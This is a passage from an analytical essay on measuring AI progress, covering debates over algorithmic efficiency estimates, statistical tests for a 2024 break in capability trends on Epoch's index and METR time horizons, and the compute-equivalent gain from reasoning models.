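In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes draws the most sceptical conclusion, that the eight-month halving time is mostly "a weird artifact" of the method. In his example, transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets. If developers had adopted transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the budget, the regression's estimate would still include a further tenfold improvement in algorithms.

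Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have saved less than a factor of ten. He attributes up to a factor of 3 to mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 to five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and perhaps 2 to everything they left out. He counts better data, longer context windows and faster use of chips separately.

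Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on the CORE tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a roughly 600-fold drop, or a halving every nine months. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, more efficient use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. Since he chose these numbers to multiply to 600, they show only that his account is possible. He also says he wrote the post quickly and is "not remotely an expert" on the topic. Patel and Han's experiment, seven months later, supports his view better than the nanochat calculation does, because it produced a fairly similar split over nearly the same years, with 12.0 for data and 3.7 for model recipes.

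Ho accepts much of this diagnosis but still thinks progress is fast. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. This estimate also covers later stages of training. He finds it implausible that new algorithms alone explain the fall. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly saving would make it about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs are not that different.

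Ho offers two explanations. One is scale-dependent gains, which he illustrates with the same contrast between a parallel shift and a steeper line. The other is better data, including text from larger models used to train smaller ones. He cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the larger BERT and kept 97% of its capability with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, so it overstates the saving.

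Ho isn't sure that either explanation fully accounts for the numbers. He notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which favours the better-data explanation because a scale-dependent gain needs more compute. He adds that better data could itself change the slope.

The explanation matters for what forecasters call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems automate AI research and speed up their own improvement without more hardware. In most models of this process, Ho says, past gains come from research effort, or from research effort and the compute used for experiments. If many of those gains came from using old ideas in larger training runs, the models overestimate how much progress additional research would bring. But some of them also assume that software efficiency grows only threefold a year, which Ho now considers too low.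 Given both problems, he considers such an explosion less likely than he did before, but still possible.

Forethought asks what would happen if training budgets stopped growing. Using the first version of Gundlach's results, it calculates a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 with the historical growth in compute (a halving time of about 7 months), but only a 155-fold gain for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOPs (about 13 months). Almost all of the smaller gain comes from one event, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. If the future resembles the past, forecasts of progress at a fixed budget should therefore be lower.

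Forethought then explains why a forecaster might raise them instead. If some methods become useful only above a certain budget, each increase in compute makes new improvements possible. Large budgets also make those improvements easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one might now be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers would be unlikely to overlook it. If developers raised their budgets from 10^27 to 10^32 FLOPs and then held them there, they might find many methods that would have shown no benefit at the old level. Progress could then continue quickly at a fixed budget until they had used up those methods.

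The case for a lower forecast is at least based on measurements, although applying them to current budgets requires a long extrapolation. A higher forecast depends on kinds of methods that nobody has explored yet. These unexplored methods give forecasters good reason to trust past rates less and to widen their range in both directions, since the next set could also yield very few improvements.

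## Whether breaks in the capability trend reveal a new paradigm

Estimating algorithmic efficiency requires knowing how much compute each model used, but a simpler test needs only release dates and capability scores. Researchers plot the best score over time and look for a trend break, a date after which the scores follow a different line. Two widely used series of scores became steeper in 2024, the year OpenAI released o1, the first of the "reasoning models" trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. The timing suggests, but does not establish, that the break marks the arrival of a new paradigm.

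### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark can't provide a long series, because early models score near zero on the hard tests and recent ones score near 100% on the easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* joins many tests into one scale by estimating a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness α for each benchmark:

expected score = σ(α·(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models tested on both an easier and a harder benchmark make it possible to place the two on the same scale. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, but no dates or compute budgets. Even so, the estimated capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line over time.

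Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which started with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

### Finding the break

For Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, researchers took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. They compared a single straight line with a line that bends once:

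score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

In the bent-line model, the score rises by b points per year until date τ and by b + c points per year afterwards. A program tried 5,000 possible dates and chose the one that left the smallest squared errors. The bent line has four parameters and the straight line has two, so the bent line always fits at least as well. Researchers therefore use criteria that penalise extra parameters, such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC). On their scale, the bend improved the fit by about 9, which is more than the penalty for its two extra parameters (4 under AIC and 5.7 under BIC).

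The best date was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, which is 85% faster, although Epoch's headline rounds this to 90%. To check the result, the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the 17 records. The bent line won in 90% of the samples on AIC and about 80% on BIC. When they resampled the whole dataset, the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the date of the break from March 2023 to August 2024. (Both are 90% intervals.)

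These checks make a change of pace likely but don't establish its shape. The best score rose by only 1.5 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then by 15 points in the eight months to the full version of o1 in December 2024. From then until the end of 2025, it rose at a fairly steady 12 to 14 points a year. Individual scores are also uncertain; the interval for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133.

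*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how often this kind of analysis finds breaks that aren't there. The researchers simulated models and benchmarks, fitted the capability scores, and counted an acceleration whenever the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a chosen factor. With moderate noise, they detected a real doubling of the pace within two to three months. But when the simulated pace never changed, they found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

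On the real data, the same procedure found a break in April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just under the threshold of 2. This adds little to Epoch's result, because both analyses use the same collection of benchmark scores.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a harder test, fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and predicting the following six months. It then moved the cutoff forward one model at a time and repeated the comparison. It also checked whether dropping any single model changed which curve predicted best. On the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

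Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the growth rate is uncertain. The two lines may also exaggerate the difference between the methods, because laboratories have put much of their best work into reasoning models. On a fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and there is only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch adds that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

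### Capability measured in human time

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, measures capability by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems. For each AI model, it then fits the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

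p = σ(β·(log h − log t))

The value h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and β sets how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that it does not mean the model can work unsupervised for two hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the full series from 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These periods overlap, so comparing them isn't a proper test for a break. Epoch ran its break test on METR's older figures and found that growth became 40% faster in October 2024, a much smaller change than a fall in doubling time from 196 to 89 days would imply.

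The choice of tasks explains part of the gap. METR had just expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The expansion also cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days, even though most of the AI models were the same.

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a statistical mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. A penalty on β had made every fitted curve too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so progress looked too fast. Correcting the mistake reduced recent horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the 2024–2025 pace.

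Other uncertainties are larger. The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out the tasks it has published. Only five of the 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more have a measured human time, and the rest rely on estimates. Random errors in these estimates probably make the longest ones too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best models.

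These errors could considerably change the size of the acceleration, but they are unlikely to have produced all of it. At the recent pace of one doubling every 89 days, horizons double 8.2 times in two years, compared with 3.7 times at the long-run average of 196 days. For errors to explain the whole difference, the latest horizons would have to be overestimated by a factor of more than 20 relative to those of two years earlier.

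The series is less useful for judging progress since then. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A further acceleration or slowdown beyond that level would be very hard to see.

### Why time is the wrong axis

A scaling slope describes what a model gains from more compute, but these charts have years on the horizontal axis. Suppose that

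score = k·log(compute × efficiency)

Here k is the slope, the number of points gained each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor. With the growth rates that Ord cited, fourfold a year for compute and threefold for algorithmic efficiency, the score rises by k·log 12 each year. A 90% speed-up could come from any of these changes:

| Source of the 90% speed-up | Slope k | Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year |
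|---|---|---|---|
| None (the old pace) | 1 | 4× | 3× |
| Steeper slope | 1.9 | 4× | 3× |
| Faster growth in compute | 1 | 37× | 3× |
| Faster growth in efficiency | 1 | 4× | 28× |
| Both growing faster | 1 | 14× | 8× |

All four changes would produce the same break on a chart of capability over time, but only one involves a steeper scaling curve. In the last row, the logarithms of compute and efficiency both grow 90% faster, and k stays the same.

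A temporary rush of compute into a new stage of training could cause a break in the capability trend that later disappears. No laboratory could raise its total training compute 37-fold a year for long, but the compute used for reasoning training, the reinforcement-learning stage that turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, started from a small base. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* considers what happens if this compute grows tenfold every few months, in line with the increase from o1 to o3. At that rate, it would match the total compute of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. Its growth would then have to slow to the overall rate of about fourfold a year, and progress might slow with it. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* makes a similar argument and forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

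One remedy is to estimate k directly from models that share a recipe but differ in compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could do this for only three families of openly available models, each with four members. It found k = 0.18 for the first generation of Meta's LLaMA, 0.20 for the second and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. The highest value is 1.7 times the lowest, and the newest family has the shallowest slope, the opposite of what we would expect if newer models had steeper slopes. The researchers distrusted the figure for LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it. None of these families consists of reasoning models, so the estimates mainly show how imprecise this kind of measurement is.

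Even a clear increase in k might come from the index itself. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares Epoch's index to IQ, whose intervals are set by the statistical model, so ten points near 130 may be a different amount of improvement from ten points near 150. It also warns that the breaks in Epoch's and METR's series may come from a shared measurement artefact. Stretching the upper part of the scale would make recent progress look faster and raise k for every method. Any such rescaling leaves the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) unchanged.

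### Reasoning models and the 2024 break

Reasoning models are the natural explanation for the break, but their release dates match it only loosely. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, about five months after the break in Epoch's index and more than three weeks after the end of the 90% interval for the break's date. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem, noting a fit in which the faster trend starts in February or March 2024 and includes several models without built-in reasoning.

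The fitted date can be misleading, however, because Epoch's two line segments have to meet. Suppose a score rises by 8 points a year for four years, with one extra jump of 10 points after two years and nine months, about where o1-preview falls in Epoch's series. If the scores are evenly spaced and have no noise, the best-fitting bent line turns upwards seven and a half months before the jump, and its slope rises from 8 to about 15 points a year. These numbers are close to Epoch's, even though the yearly pace in the example is the same before and after the jump.

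A one-time jump can't explain all of the acceleration. The index rose 12 to 14 points a year after o1, compared with 8.3 before the break. Some of the faster progress also came before any reasoning model was released. In May 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 5 points above GPT-4 Turbo. Still, a large one-time gain could account for much of the measured acceleration.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models to their benchmark scores, and used it to calculate each reasoning model's CEG over the ordinary model it was probably built on. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about ninefold. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, the central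 estimate was about tenfold, with a range of 1 to 100. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the ordinary model's training compute.

Only part of this gain comes from better training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally in logarithmic terms, so a tenfold gain would be the product of a roughly threefold gain from each. Extended thinking made the model produce 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which the CEG does not account for.

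The estimate also depends on the task. Ho and Berg found essentially no average improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks they could check, and little on tests of creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. They had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional reasoning training, and they ignored other improvements to the ordinary models, which could make the gain look too small.

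The capabilities index provides a rough check on Ho and Berg's range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking scores 7.5 points above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 scores 12.5 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. If 8.3 points correspond to a twelvefold increase in effective compute, as in the example where compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold, these differences correspond to increases of about 9 and 41 times, both within the range.

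A gain of this size could explain much of the acceleration without any change in slope. Raising yearly efficiency growth from 3-fold to 28-fold takes an additional factor of about 9. One tenfold advance would supply that, but only for a single year. Keeping the pace 90% faster for the 20 months from April 2024 to December 2025 takes an additional factor of about 42 in total, and a constant tenfold gain covers about three-fifths of that on a logarithmic scale. The gain would cover none of it at the low end of Ho and Berg's range and more than all of it at the high end.

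Epoch researchers have described reasoning models differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls them a paradigm shift, and Ho and Berg use much the same phrase. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* treats them as continuous with earlier innovations, at least in how laboratories divide compute between developing models and serving users. The trend data can't show which description is right, because a constant gain of about 40 and a gain that grows with compute would both fit the first 20 months.

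### What would show a growing gain

A laboratory could settle the question by training a family of ordinary models with one recipe at several compute budgets, for example from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOPs. It would then give each model reasoning training in proportion to its original compute, and test every model with the same limit on thinking tokens. If the reasoning versions performed like ordinary models trained with 10 times the compute at every budget, the gain would be constant. If the multiple were 3 at 10^22 FLOPs and 10 at 10^24, the gain would grow as C^0.26, which is equivalent to raising k by about 26%. That would be a change of slope, though far smaller than the 90% in the table.

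The laboratory would also have to vary the amount of reasoning training separately. The resulting curves are often S-shaped, as in the reinforcement-learning experiments of Khatri and colleagues, so a laboratory that compared models at only one training length could mistake an early advantage for a permanent one. It would also have to avoid training the small models on answers from larger reasoning models, because that would give them some of the benefit of a much larger budget and could hide a gain that grows with scale.

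Published results fall well short of this. Ho and Berg's two main comparisons start from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took about 4×10^25 and 3×10^25 FLOPs to train by Epoch's estimates. These budgets are too close to show much about how the gain changes with scale. Ho and Berg had too few data points to fit a scaling curve for the Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families, and they had no compute estimates for Gemini. Llama had no clear reasoning counterpart.

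Leading developers rarely publish the missing numbers. Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether o3 came from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's training compute between 2×10^25 and 2×10^26 FLOPs, and its figure for Grok 4 relies partly on a slide from the launch presentation. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho says there isn't enough public data on compute used after pre-training to work out a reliable trend. If the original budget is uncertain by a factor of ten, so is any gain calculated from it, and a rise in that gain from 10 to 13 between two generations of models would be impossible to see.

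Outside researchers could run the experiment with open models at smaller budgets, but the result might not hold at larger ones. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already solves some of the problems, because otherwise there are no successes to reward. The smallest models might therefore gain nothing, while slightly larger ones gain a lot. The slope would look much steeper over that narrow range, even if the gain stayed constant at every larger budget.
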